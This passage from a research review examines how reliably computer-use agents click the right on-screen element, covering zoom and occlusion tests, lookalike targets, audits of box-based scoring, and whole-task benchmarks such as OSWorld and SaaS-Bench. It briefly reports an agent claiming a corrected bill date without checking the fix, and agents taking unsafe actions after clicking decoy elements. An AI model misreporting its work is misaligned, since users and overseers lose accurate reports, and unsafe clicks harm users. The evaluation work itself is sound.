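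This is roughly the flip rate that Wang and colleagues found for restyled web pages. The two rates aren't directly comparable because ScreenSpot-Pro's targets are much smaller. Zhang, Pan and colleagues found that instability increased with smaller targets and higher resolutions. Still, the border result suggests that many of the flips on restyled pages may have little to do with style. Researchers could test this by adding a plain border to the same web pages and using that flip rate as a baseline.

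The border moved GTA1-7B's predicted point by an average of 193 pixels. The new point must often have been in a different part of the screen, since a small imprecision wouldn't move a click that far.

Zhang, Pan and colleagues used this instability to improve accuracy. Their method shows the model several views of the same screen, groups nearby predicted points, and clicks the centre of the largest group. Correct predictions tend to cluster because they all fall inside the target's box, while wrong ones tend to scatter. They tested several kinds of view with GTA1-7B.

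| Views of the screen | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|
| One full screenshot | 49.8% |
| Four views made by adding borders | 57.3% |
| Four crops, not enlarged | 59.1% |
| Four crops, enlarged to twice their size | 61.7% |

Borders account for 7.5 of the 11.9 points gained, even though they add no detail. The model could therefore already recognise many of the targets it originally missed.

### Training models to agree with themselves

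*Spatially Stable GUI Grounding via Zoom Consistency Loss* (ICML 2026) similarly argues that models already have enough visual understanding of the target, and attributes their errors on crowded, high-resolution screens to a lack of "stable spatial focus".

Its remedy adds a term to the training objective. The model predicts one point on the full screenshot and another on an enlarged crop, and the new term penalises disagreement between the two. The term supplements ordinary training because a model could be consistently wrong. Accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro rose by 3.8 points, which is useful because the trained model needs only one view of the screen and no extra computation in use. The gains from showing a model several views are much larger.

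Training on altered pages was less successful. Wang and colleagues trained six versions of UI-TARS-1.5-7B, five on zoomed, restyled or small-text pages and one on ordinary GUI data. Zoom still caused a significant loss of accuracy in 23 of 24 comparisons, and hits still became misses about twice as often as misses became hits. Training on 25,000 altered examples for three passes also lowered average accuracy on the original pages, from 63.3% to 61.4%. But this training adjusted only 0.042% of the model's parameters, so more extensive training might work better.

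Unstable focus probably isn't the only problem. *BAMI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces errors on ScreenSpot-Pro to two main causes, imprecision on high-resolution images and confusion between elements in intricate interfaces. Steadier clicks don't help with the second, because the model selects the wrong element. The paper's method narrows the view and then chooses among candidates, and it raised one 7B model's score from 51.9% to 57.8% without training.

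### Crowded desktops and covered targets

In *WinDeskGround*, Zhao, Chen and Wang (2026) built desktop scenes and controlled the number of windows, how much of the target was visible, and how many windows contained similar elements. They started with 585 screenshots of real application windows and 1,356 instruction-target pairs. A program placed each target window on a 2560 × 1440 Windows desktop and added others around it, putting applications where people tend to keep them, with chat windows near the edge and browsers in the middle.

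The first tests varied one factor at a time. Scores for UGround-7B, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and InfiGUI-G1-7B stayed between 70% and 80% with as many as 12 windows on the screen. OS-Atlas-7B was also stable, but at about 50%. A crowded desktop therefore isn't much of a problem for these models if the target is fully visible.

Covering the target had a much larger effect. The three best models scored above 75% when the whole target was visible and below 20% when only 30 to 50% of it was visible. In one example, a window covered part of the "Paste" option in a menu. The text was still partly legible, but UGround-7B clicked a similar, fully visible icon elsewhere.

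Similar elements in other windows made little difference in the one-factor test. But the program always placed those windows behind the target, so the model had a strong hint about which window mattered. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the result may understate the difficulty.

They also combined the factors into five levels of difficulty. The second level, which they call "common usage", has four to six windows, with 80 to 90% of the target visible. InfiGUI-G1-7B scored 61.6% at this level and UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored 59.8%, while both scored more than 80% on a single window. At the hardest level, with 10 to 15 windows and 30 to 50% of the target visible, both models scored about 10 to 11%.

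Faulty items explain some of the low scores at the hardest level. When Zhao and colleagues checked the data at that level, only 79.6% of the boxes were accurate, 83.0% of the targets were clickable, and 15.4% of the items had several valid targets. Even if these faults never overlapped and always caused a miss, a perfect model could still score 47%. The models therefore do have a large weakness, but their exact scores at that level are unreliable.

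The occlusion test may also penalise reasonable behaviour. A person who wants to click a half-hidden button would often bring its window to the front first, and an agent could do the same. But WinDeskGround allows only one click, which has to land on the target.

### Smaller windows and closer crops

Jandial and colleagues found that changing a target's surroundings had a much larger effect. They placed each of their Windows screenshots on a desktop background, as if the application were running in a smaller window, and repeated their test of varied descriptions. All 12 models missed more often. Operator's out-of-box rate rose from 13.5% to 33.1%, UI-TARS-1.5-7B's from 20.6% to 38.9%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 41.2% to 73.1%.

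This seems to conflict with WinDeskGround's stable results for up to 12 windows, but target size may explain the difference. Zhao and colleagues added windows without resizing the existing ones, whereas Jandial and colleagues shrank the whole application relative to the image. Shrinking the application did much more harm than adding windows, even though the background was plain, so target size probably matters more than clutter. This would also fit the zoom results, but it isn't certain because the experiments also used different targets and instructions.

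Jandial and colleagues tested whether a closer view helps by cropping the screen around the target and its neighbours. They saw no clear benefit, which suggests that small targets are not the whole problem. Eight models missed more often and four missed slightly less often. UI-TARS-1.5-7B's out-of-box rate rose to 33.2%, while Operator's stayed almost unchanged at 14.0%.

Cropping helps considerably on ScreenSpot-Pro, where targets are tiny. Jandial and colleagues deliberately chose large, visible targets, so there was less to gain from enlarging them. The crop may also have removed landmarks. The instruction "Click the Pictures icon in the Illustrations section" is harder to follow if the crop cuts out the section's label.

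For all 12 models, the clicks for each target scattered less after cropping. That isn't good evidence of greater consistency, because a crop leaves less room for clicks to scatter.

### Lookalike and missing elements

Some screens are difficult because they contain a near-copy of the target or don't contain the target at all. In *Evaluating and Easing Hallucinations for GUI Grounding*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues built GUI-HalluBench to test both situations with 1,000 English and 1,000 Chinese items. In about 40% of the items, the target has a lookalike, such as a tennis icon near one for table tennis. In the other 60%, the target, such as a "Bus Ticket" icon, isn't on the screen, and the model should decline.

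| Model | Hit, lookalike present (English) | Declined, target absent (English) | Average, both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.2% | 67.8% | 66.0% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 66.0% | 62.5% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4o | 47.2% | 69.4% | 57.2% |
| JEDI-7B | 63.3% | 43.5% | 51.8% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 50.8% | 41.1% | 45.1% |

The benchmark has no matching screens without the lookalikes, so its scores on lookalike screens don't show how much the lookalikes reduce accuracy.

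The results for absent targets depend on how the test allows a model to decline. The prompt specifies that output "must be only" four coordinates, so a model that follows it can't report that the element is missing. Some of the apparent overconfidence may therefore come from following the prompt. JEDI-7B declined on 43.5% of the English items here but on only 7.4% of the impossible items in OSWorld-G, so the refusal rate on one benchmark is a poor predictor of the rate on another.

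*VenusBench-GD* (2025) also reports that models comply with impossible requests. In one example, the instruction asks for the text "2:35 PM" in the upper right corner when the text is in the upper left. The correct response in the benchmark is to refuse, but many users would probably prefer the agent to click the text anyway. A refusal is more clearly right when the wrong click could delete or buy something.

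Zhang, Jing and colleagues link both kinds of error to poor parsing (identifying and locating the elements on a screen). Models that parsed better tended to make fewer of these errors. GPT-4o is an exception. Only 4.3% of the elements it listed on English screens matched real ones, yet it declined more often than any other untuned model except Gemini 2.0. Asking models to list the elements before answering raised their averages by only 1.5 to 2.6 points. Further training on parsing and on examples of these errors raised Qwen3-VL-8B's average from 66.0% to 73.0%, but this doesn't show which part of the training helped.

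### Which changes happen in ordinary use

Browser zoom, display scaling, different window sizes and lookalike icons are common in ordinary computer use. *RealGUINoise* (2026) includes reduced display scale and screen rotation among its real-world disturbances. Pages also often shift slightly, because a banner or an extra toolbar can push everything down by 28 pixels.

Other changes are less realistic. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their restyled pages don't look like anything a real website would publish. Random visual noise is also unlikely, because agents normally receive clean digital screenshots, not photographs. Agents seldom have to click a button that is mostly hidden, even though windows often overlap. Unrealistic tests can still show what a model relies on, but their miss rates shouldn't be read as estimates of how often it would fail in real use.

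*Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) points out that robustness studies have mostly used artificial or temporary changes and have neglected lasting differences between users' personalised interfaces. Two people may open the same application and see different records, recommendations and shortcuts.

How much these screen changes matter depends on where the agent runs. A company that hosts an agent on its own virtual machine can fix the zoom at 100%, maximise the window and keep other applications closed, but it can't stop a website from changing its design. An agent on someone's own computer has to work with whatever zoom, windows and settings that person uses.

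The size of these effects in current models is uncertain, because the tests of zoom and window arrangement used models from 2024 and 2025. GTA1-7B, the strongest model in the zoom test, scores 92.4% on ScreenSpot-v2, while the 35B version of Qwen-UI-Agent reaches 96.7%, according to the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*. Newer models may lose less accuracy when the screen changes, but a higher score on unchanged screens doesn't establish that. PointerBench includes newer frontier models, but Sacco and colleagues fixed every screenshot at 1024 × 768, partly because fine targets become harder to hit as they take up less of the image, so its scores don't show how those models respond to a change of scale.

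## Audits of the scoring rule, which find correct clicks marked wrong

All the tests so far count a click as a miss if it lands outside the annotated box. Some of those clicks would have done what the instruction asked, so a benchmark score can also be too low. On web pages, audits find that between one in seven and one in three rejected clicks were valid. Crediting them typically adds two points or less to a model's score, far less than models lose when they get relational instructions.

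### Judging a click by what it does

A web shop usually shows each product as a card with an image and a title, and clicking either one opens the product's page. If the annotator drew the box around the title, a click on the image does what the user wanted but scores zero.

*Right Click, Wrong Box* proposes that a click should count as correct if it has the same outcome as clicking the annotated target. Let o(s, p) be the outcome of clicking point p when the interface is in state s. Let o_b be the most common outcome among points inside the box b, ignoring points where nothing happens. The correct points are then

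$$E(s,b) = \{\,p : o(s,p) = o_b\,\}$$

Box scoring uses b in place of E(s, b), so it rejects valid clicks outside the box and accepts clicks inside it that do nothing.

To find the outcome of a click, the researchers built a program that they call a probe. It works as follows:

1. The probe hovers over the point and records the page, so that hover effects don't count as part of the outcome.
2. It clicks, waits for any resulting requests to finish, and records the page again. It blocks requests that would load a new page or change data on the server, so every click starts from the same state.
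3. It assigns the first outcome that fits from a fixed list: opening a page, opening a window, sending data, opening a dialog, visibly changing the page, or no effect.

For the product card, both clicks would open the same address, so the probe counts them as equivalent. A click on an "Add to basket" button would send data instead and would still count as a miss.

The researchers ran the probe on Gitea, a web application where programmers store and review code, and on an online shop built with Django Oscar. Box scoring was wrong for some points on 17.7% of Gitea's working targets and 31.2% of the shop's, mainly because more than one element did the same thing. On Gitea, for example, a commit's identifier and its message both open the commit.

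They then executed the clicks of three models on 3,586 Gitea items and 1,147 shop items, with instructions such as *Click the link "1.25.0"*.

| Application | Model | Box scoring | Outcome scoring | Rejected clicks that were valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gitea | UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 82.3% | 84.3% | 20.5% |
| Gitea | GTA1-7B | 81.1% | 83.2% | 19.9% |
| Gitea | Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.7% | 81.9% | 17.6% |
| Shop | UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 91.3% | 93.0% | 34.0% |
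| Shop | GTA1-7B | 90.1% | 92.6% | 38.1% |
| Shop | Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.3% | 92.3% | 29.7% |

The gains of about two points may be underestimates, because the probe also marks some clicks inside the box as failures. When the researchers clicked the exact centre of every box, 1.9% of the clicks on Gitea and 1.3% of those in the shop didn't reproduce the expected outcome. For UI-Venus-1.5-8B on Gitea, valid clicks outside the box add 3.6 points, but failures inside the box subtract 1.6. If those failures are mostly measurement error, box scoring understates accuracy on these applications by 3 to 4 points.

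Most of the valid clicks on Gitea come from 193 items whose text appears on several elements that do the same thing. Models hit 29 to 35% of these items under box scoring but 91 to 100% under outcome scoring.

Another 301 Gitea items have text that matches several elements with different outcomes, and the models hit about a third of them under either rule. Many of the misses probably result from ambiguous instructions, since "Delete" can't identify one of several delete links. Misses on these items make up about a third of UI-Venus-1.5-8B's rejected clicks. About half of its apparent errors on Gitea are either these misses or valid clicks, so they are not clear errors by the model. Benchmarks with human-reviewed instructions should have fewer such cases.

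The share for the shop may be unusually high. The researchers filled the shop with placeholder images that have the product's name written on them, so a model that matches text has a second place to click. Real product photographs often have no such text.

### The audit of ScreenSpot-v2

Clicks can't be executed on ScreenSpot-v2's screenshots, so the researchers applied the same rule by human judgement. They collected the misses of 11 models (eight with 3 billion parameters and three with 7 or 8 billion), merged clicks that were almost in the same place, and judged a random sample of 360 without seeing which model had made each click. Two independent reviewers checked 60 of them and agreed with each other on 98.3%.

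Excluding 17 unclear cases, 6.4% of the rejected clicks were valid (95% interval 4.3 to 9.5%). The share was 14.4% on web screenshots and about 1% on mobile and desktop ones. Web pages often have several places to click for the same action, while a native control usually has one. The valid clicks typically landed on a checkbox's label, or on a project's title when the target box covered only the logo next to it.

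*Seg2Click* (2026) describes a miss in which a model clicked the label of a radio button, and notes that a static screenshot can't show whether the interface would accept that click. The click on the "First Name" label that Wang and colleagues count as a text-matching error may also have worked, because on many websites clicking a label puts the cursor in its field.

Stronger models had a larger share of valid clicks among their misses. The share was 20.6% for misses that included a click from one of the three larger models, and 2.9% for misses from the smaller models alone. Crediting the valid clicks raises ScreenSpot-v2 scores by 0.2 to 1.8 points. GTA1-7B gains the most, rising from 93.4% to 95.2%, while UI-Venus-1.5-8B rises from 96.3% to 96.9%, so the gap between them shrinks from 2.9 points to 1.7. These corrections are imprecise because they rest on only 33 audited clicks for GTA1-7B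 and 20 for UI-Venus-1.5-8B.

### Random noise in one-point comparisons

These corrections are about as large as the median gap of 1.15 points between competing models. Random noise is just as large.

Part of the noise comes from the training seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with two rewards, one that credited only clicks inside the box and one that also credited clicks on equivalent elements, using three seeds for each. Changing only the seed moved the ScreenSpot-v2 score by up to 2.6 points. The broader reward was significantly better with one seed (p = 0.03) and the box reward was significantly better with another (p = 0.02), but on average there was no difference. The runs were short and the model was small, so full-scale training may vary less.

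The choice of test items adds more noise. With 1,272 items, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two of the larger models is about 1.3 to 1.5 points.

More seeds and more test items would reduce both kinds of noise, but they wouldn't remove the error from box scoring. On screenshots like those in ScreenSpot-v2, that error mostly lowers scores. It matters less when comparing two models, because correcting both scores by the same amount leaves the gap between them unchanged.

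### Faulty labels and other valid actions

*OS-ATLAS* changed 11.3% of ScreenSpot's items to make ScreenSpot-v2. Some of the edits only turned short descriptions into natural instructions, so this figure isn't quite an error rate. The revision kept the rule of one box per target. The later audit still found five items with likely annotation problems, including one that pairs the instruction "switch the temperature display to Fahrenheit" with a box around *Notifications*.

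Other benchmarks may have more faults. *AndroidControl-Curated* (2025) reports that about 30% of AndroidControl, a benchmark based on recorded phone use, had ambiguities, factual errors or valid solutions missing from the annotations. ScreenSpot-Pro probably has fewer faults, because Li and colleagues had annotators fit each box to the part of the control that responds to clicks.

In *ConClick*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied where misses land, using ten models and five datasets. Between 74 and 88% of misses hit another interface element, compared with a calculated 23 to 39% for random clicks. Different models often missed by choosing the same element, which could mean that the models share a confusion or that the element is a valid alternative.

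To find out, they had Gemini 3.5 Flash review 500 of these wrong-element clicks. It judged the annotated target to be the only correct one in 94% of cases, which leaves at most 6% for valid alternatives and faulty labels. This is close to the 6.4% in the ScreenSpot-v2 audit, but the samples differ, and the ConClick figure is not broken down for web pages. It also depends on one model's judgement of screenshots.

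Zhang and colleagues also show why it matters where a wrong click lands. If a user wants to review an invoice, a click on "Pay now" may start a payment, while a click on the background may do nothing. Box scoring counts both as equally wrong. On ScreenSpot-Pro, GUI-Libra-8B scores 5 points higher than UI-TARS-1.5-7B but clicks wrong elements more often (38.2% of all predictions versus 33.0%).

Scoring errors can be much larger when the instruction describes a goal rather than a single click. For *MobiBench*, Im, Jo and colleagues (2025) had annotators mark every valid next action in 508 phone tasks and found an average of 2.95 per step. To book a flight, for instance, a user could press "Search Flights" or type a destination first. On one set of tasks, human judges gave an agent a success rate of 32.3%, while scoring it against a single recorded path gave 16.2%.

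Wrongly rejecting a small share of the agent's actions could produce this gap, because the tasks average 9.4 steps and one rejected step fails the whole task. If wrong rejections were independent, a rate of about 7% per step would be enough to halve the success rate. Grounding instructions also leave less freedom in which action to take, because they normally specify the element to click.

### Prompts, coordinates and image size

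A model may find the right element and still score badly because the evaluator used the wrong prompt or misread its coordinates. In an extreme case, Gemini 3.7 Flash first scored very low on PointerBench because of a mismatch in coordinate scales. Smaller differences are harder to notice. For example, different papers report ScreenSpot-Pro scores of about 42% and 50% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a difference more than six times the median gap between competing models.

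Evaluators have to make many such choices. *MedSPOT* (2026), a benchmark of clinical software, uses different prompts for different families of models and converts their answers to a common scale. *PixelOne* (2026) caps one model's input at about 1 million pixels and another's at 12.8 million. A 4K screenshot has about 8.3 million pixels, so the first model would receive it at about a third of its original width and height. In work on its Phi-Ground models, Microsoft found that results also depend on whether the instruction comes before or after the image.

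A change in prompt and coordinate format can also make a new training method look more effective than it is. In *ConClick*, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 54.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro before training and 66.0% after, but the two tests used different prompts and coordinate scales. A version trained on the same examples without the new method, and tested with the same prompt as the final model, scored 62.4%. The method therefore accounts for 3.6 points of the 11.3-point gain, and some of the rest may come from the change of format.

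Higher resolution doesn't always improve accuracy. In *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) tested how well models find small symbols in architectural drawings. GPT-5.6's F1 score, which penalizes both missed symbols and false detections, was 0.89 when they shrank the drawings to 1,600 pixels and 0.33 when they sent them at full size in a high-resolution mode. On another drawing, a procedure that cut the image into tiles also shrank the symbols, and GPT-5.4 went from finding all of them to finding 75%. An agent's screenshots go through similar resizing, though these tests did not use GUIs.

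How the screen is represented can matter even more for whole tasks. Im and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 completed 4.7% of tasks when it received only screenshots. With numbered marks and a text description of the interface, it completed 32.7%, and adding summaries of earlier steps raised this to 42.7%.

A poor set-up usually makes a model look worse than it is. Developers have an incentive to find and publish the best set-up for their own model, so a published score may be higher than the one a user would get with a different prompt or image size.

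### Could scoring errors explain the drops?

The best direct evidence comes from a second test on Gitea and the shop, in which a language model that couldn't see the screen rewrote every instruction as a natural request. For example, a request to open the admin configuration page replaced the instruction that had named only the link text "1.25.0". Accuracy fell under both scoring rules. The table shows the drops in percentage points, calculated from the published accuracies.

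| Application | Model | Drop, box scoring | Drop, outcome scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gitea | UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 10.4 | 9.3 |
| Gitea | GTA1-7B | 11.7 | 10.6 |
| Gitea | Qwen3-VL-8B | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| Shop | UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 11.7 | 7.1 |
| Shop | GTA1-7B | 11.6 | 7.9 |
| Shop | Qwen3-VL-8B | 16.4 | 10.0 |

Valid clicks outside the box explain at most about a tenth of the drop on Gitea, but a third or more of the drop in the shop. Bad instructions could explain much of what remains. The researchers read 100 of the rewritten instructions and found 10 clearly unfit, for example because they described a checkbox as a text field. If every such instruction turned a hit into a miss, the score would fall by 8 to 9 points. Some models probably clicked the right element anyway, so the real effect should be smaller.

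For relational instructions, a simple calculation limits how much valid clicks could explain. Suppose that a share q of the rejected clicks is valid under both direct and relational instructions. If the accuracies are A_d and A_r, the corrected drop is

$$[A_d + q(1-A_d)] - [A_r + q(1-A_r)] = (A_d - A_r)(1-q)$$

If q were 38%, the highest share in the table of executed clicks, the drops in GUI-Perturbed would shrink from 56, 42 and 27 points to about 35, 26 and 17. The true q is probably lower, because many valid clicks on the live applications landed on another copy of the text in the instruction, and relational instructions don't give the target's text.

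Ambiguous wording is a more serious possibility. The manual review of GUI-Perturbed checked for matching text, matching element type and duplicate targets, but these checks don't rule out a second element in the stated direction. In a row of links, several may be "to the left of 'Side effects'", even if most people would choose the nearest.

Even so, ambiguity is unlikely to explain the whole drop. If every relational instruction fitted two elements and UI-TARS-1.5-7B chose between them at random, it would still hit about 45% of targets, but it hit only 35%. GTA1-7B hit 66% with the same instructions, so at least that share could be followed as intended. However, GTA1-7B may have learned from the UI-Vision items in its training data to choose the nearest element in ambiguous cases, which the benchmark counts as correct.

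Valid alternative clicks probably matter very little for the varied descriptions of Windows elements, since only about 1% of rejected desktop clicks in the ScreenSpot-v2 audit were valid. Faulty instructions are the larger concern for these descriptions.

A standard score can be too high or too low overall, again depending on the share of relational instructions. Box scoring makes GTA1-7B's ScreenSpot-v2 score about 1.8 points too low, while relational instructions lower its accuracy by 27 points. The two effects cancel if about 7% of instructions are relational, or nearly 10% if valid clicks are also counted as correct under relational instructions. The score would slightly underestimate accuracy in actual use if the share were lower, and overestimate it if the share were higher. This calculation ignores zoom and other changes to the screen.

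Nobody has executed the clicks that models make in response to relational instructions, or measured how often people would choose the annotated target. Flip rates also include cases where both clicks have the same outcome, such as when a model clicks a product's title on one version of a page and its image on another, and no study has counted these cases. Studies have executed clicks in only two web applications and for no current frontier models, so the size of the correction for a model such as GPT-6 Astra is unknown.

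## Evidence from agents carrying out whole tasks

A missed click matters to a user only if it stops the agent from finishing a job or causes harm. Tests of whole tasks show that computer-use agents are often unreliable. An agent that completes a task once may fail on the next attempt, and a pop-up or a redesigned page makes failure more likely. But none of these tests measures how many failures begin with a missed click, and they offer only partial evidence about causes, which points to planning more often than to grounding.

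### How small error rates add up

If a task takes 20 clicks, all of which must hit their targets, and each click has the same independent chance of hitting, an agent with 95% accuracy per click finishes 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of its tasks. At 99%, it finishes 82%. This four-point gain on a grounding benchmark would then more than double the number of finished tasks.

This calculation leaves out recovery. An agent sees a new screenshot after each click, so it can notice that the wrong menu opened, close it and try again. Let p be the chance that the first click hits, d the share of misses that the agent notices and can undo, and r the chance that its second attempt hits. The chance of getting through one step is then

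$$p + (1-p)\,d\,r$$

With p = 95%, d = 80% and r = 95%, each step succeeds 98.8% of the time and the agent finishes about 79% of its tasks instead of 36%. But a deterministic model that gets the same instruction on the same screen will click the same wrong place again, so r is zero and the agent still finishes only 36% of its tasks. A retry helps only if the agent changes something, for example by rewording the instruction or zooming in.

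The calculation also assumes that misses are independent. If an agent misses half the clicks in the hardest tenth of its tasks and none in the rest, it is still 95% accurate, but it finishes at least 90% of its tasks. The 36% figure therefore illustrates the risk in long tasks, but it doesn't reliably predict how often a particular agent will finish them.

### The same task, ten times

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, measured repeatability by running agents on the same OSWorld tasks several times. Agent S3, an agent framework using GPT-5, solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs and about 36% in all ten. It therefore succeeded in some runs and failed in others on about 42% of the tasks.

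The agent's average success rate over three runs was 57.6%. If it had that same chance of success on every task, it would have solved only 0.4% of the tasks in all ten of ten runs. The tasks evidently differ a lot in difficulty, with many that the agent can nearly always do, some that it never does, and a large group in between.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues looked for the causes in randomness during execution, ambiguous instructions, and plans that vary from run to run. The table shows the share of tasks that each of three agents solved in all three runs.

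| Condition | GPT-5 (Agent S3) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the screen | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clarified instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Clarified instructions and a plan refined from earlier runs | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |
| Up to five retries with feedback | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

When three smaller models were made deterministic, so that the same input always produced the same output, two became more consistent and one became less so. Even then, OpenCUA solved 25.9% of tasks on average but only 18.0% in all three runs. Since the model no longer varied, its runs must have diverged because something on the computer did, such as how quickly a page loaded. This fits the finding that a 28-pixel border can move a model's click to another part of the screen. However, a slightly different screenshot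 could just as well have changed the model's plan as the location of its click.

The cosmetic changes are this study's closest test of rendering. They significantly reduced Claude's consistency, while the drop for GPT-5 was not significant and Kimi hardly changed. Claude's average success rate fell from 70.2% to 67.5%, a smaller drop than in its consistency. The 67.5% is an average over three runs, one of which used the original screen, so success on the altered screens alone probably fell by about 4 percentage points.

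Clarifying ambiguous instructions helped all three agents, and helped GPT-5 most. The researchers used the scripts that check the results to write the clarifications, so part of the gain comes from telling the agent what the scripts check for. A user's request might be clear enough to a person and still not match the script.

**Varying plans.** The researchers then had the agents learn from earlier attempts by extracting a plan from several runs and refining it. This helped GPT-5 and, to a lesser extent, Kimi. It did not help Claude, possibly because Claude tends to solve tasks by writing code, and the program that reviewed its runs had trouble detecting what the code had changed.

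The study doesn't attribute the gap between 78% and 36% to grounding, but it doesn't rule grounding out either, because it never tested grounding separately. A change of plan may lead the agent to a screen with harder targets, where a missed click would look like an effect of planning. Even with clarified instructions and a refined plan, GPT-5 solved 72.5% of tasks on average but only 65.1% in all three runs, and some of that remaining inconsistency could come from its clicks.

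These results also limit what can be concluded from a headline OSWorld score. According to Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, some agents now solve more OSWorld tasks than the human baseline. Published scores usually come from a single run, an average of several, or the best of several, and none of these shows how many tasks an agent would solve every time. This is also true of scores on OSWorld-Verified, the corrected version of the benchmark. A high score also doesn't establish that an agent clicks accurately, because an agent that writes a script to edit a spreadsheet may need very few clicks.

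### Repeated runs in longer workflows

*SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) tests agents on 106 tasks in 23 real business applications, in areas such as accounting, healthcare administration and project management. Most tasks involve at least two applications and take more than 100 steps. A program verifies several checkpoints for each task, such as whether an invoice exists and has the right date.

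The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, earned 43.9% of the checkpoint points but fully completed only 4 of the 106 tasks (3.8%). Shi, Li and colleagues explain this gap with the same compounding formula. An agent with a 95% chance of passing each of 12 independent checkpoints would complete 54% of tasks, and they call near-zero completion at the actual pass rates "a mathematical inevitability".

The formula gets the direction right but exaggerates the effect. With 12 checkpoints at 43.9% each, it predicts that the agent would complete about 0.005% of tasks, but the agent completed 3.8%. The gap is partly due to short tasks. On tasks with six or fewer checkpoints, the average score was 65%, which would give a completion rate of about 7.5% for six independent checkpoints. Checkpoints within a task also tend to succeed or fail together.

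In one bookkeeping task, a single mistake caused multiple checkpoints to fail. The agent had to create a company called Arcturus Digital as a customer, but it filled in the form so that it created an individual, Elena Vasquez, and then attached the invoices and a payment to that record. The checkpoint for the customer was worth 1 point out of 33, but the agent lost 10 points because of the mistake. It misunderstood how the application distinguishes people from companies, and nothing in the description suggests that it missed the control it was aiming for.

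An agent can notice an error and still fail to recover from it. In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 saw that a bill had the wrong date and opened the form to correct it, but it didn't check whether the correction had worked and finished by reporting the intended date. In the formula for recovery, this failure lowers d even though the agent noticed the problem.

Results varied widely between runs that started from identical conditions. The scores below run from 0 to 1.

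| Task | Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee grievance | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Expense claim | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Expense claim | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Expense claim | Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

These cases were selected, so they probably overstate the typical spread. Across all tasks, taking the best of three runs instead of a single run raised the scores of four models by roughly 8 points.

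Shi, Li and colleagues also sorted the failures. The most common was a missing record, where the agent never created what it was supposed to. They take this to mean that planning and navigation are the main bottleneck. But grounding problems did appear in healthcare and document applications, where agents confused fields in dense forms.

But this benchmark is a weak test of grounding from screenshots, because all the agents worked through browser-use, a program that reads the page's code and lets the model choose from a numbered list of elements. An agent choosing from this list can pick the wrong element, but it can't pick the right one and then click in the wrong place. Agents that have to give coordinates might have more trouble with the same forms.

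### Pop-ups, interruptions and misleading pages

*RealGUINoise* tests agents under everyday disturbances, with the same task in a clean and a disturbed version. It has 207 tasks, 172 on the web and 35 on phones, and 42 types of disturbance in four groups:

- visual, such as cookie banners, small text and low-contrast colours
- temporal, such as an incoming call
- behavioural, where controls respond in unexpected ways
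- logical, such as misleading or contradictory labels

The study tested seven agent frameworks. Six used GPT-5.5, and Claude Computer Use used Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had three attempts of up to ten steps, and a task counted as solved if at least one attempt succeeded.

Every agent solved fewer tasks with disturbances. Self-Operating Computer, the strongest, fell from 85.6% to 71.4%, and WebVoyager fell from 31.3% to 17.9%. The two phone agents both solved 40.0% of the clean tasks (14 of 35), but with disturbances Mobile-Agent-E solved 25.7% (9 tasks) and AppAgent only 8.6% (3 tasks). The difference between the phone agents is large, but it is imprecise because there were only 35 tasks.

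The measure probably understates the harm from disturbances, because it ignores failed attempts as long as one succeeds. If disturbances lowered an agent's success rate per attempt from 80% to 60%, and attempts were independent, the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts would fall only from 99% to 94%. A user who runs each task once would see the full 20-point drop.

Disturbances also led to more unsafe actions. Claude Computer Use avoided unsafe actions in 98.6% of clean runs and 78.6% of disturbed ones, and AppAgent's rate fell from 100% to 54.3%. Some disturbances are designed to attract a wrong click, such as a fake search bar that leads to a page reading "You are hijacked!" An agent could click the fake bar exactly where it intended to, so accurate grounding offers little protection.

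Visual disturbances reduced the number of solved tasks the least, by 16.0%, compared with 23.1% for behavioural, 26.7% for logical and 35.3% for temporal disturbances. This is some evidence that appearance matters less than timing and meaning in whole tasks. However, the effects of visual disturbances varied widely. Greyscale blurring had almost no effect, while embedding one page inside another was among the most harmful changes.

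Visual disturbances generally did less harm to agents that choose coordinates than to agents that choose from a list of elements. The opposite should have happened if imprecise clicking were the main weakness.

| Agent | How it chooses a target | Solved tasks lost to visual disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Computer Use | Coordinates | 6.6% |
| Self-Operating Computer | Coordinates | 10.1% |
| Mobile-Agent-E | Coordinates | 12.5% |
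| WebVoyager | Element list | 20.0% |
| Browser-Use | Element list | 41.4% |
| AppAgent | Element list | 62.5% |
| OpenManus | Tool calls, no screenshot | 6.2% |

*RealGUINoise* rightly calls this pattern exploratory, because the frameworks differ in many other respects and the two phone percentages imply that each agent's loss was measured on only eight solved tasks. The result is still evidence against the idea that coordinate clicking is always the fragile part, and it suggests that reading the page's code doesn't protect an agent from changes in the page's appearance.

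Agents also took different steps when the screen was disturbed. Even when both the clean and the disturbed run succeeded, the edit distance between their sequences of steps averaged 81% of the clean run's length. That figure is hard to interpret without the same comparison between two clean runs, since agents often vary their steps anyway.

### Six designs for the same websites

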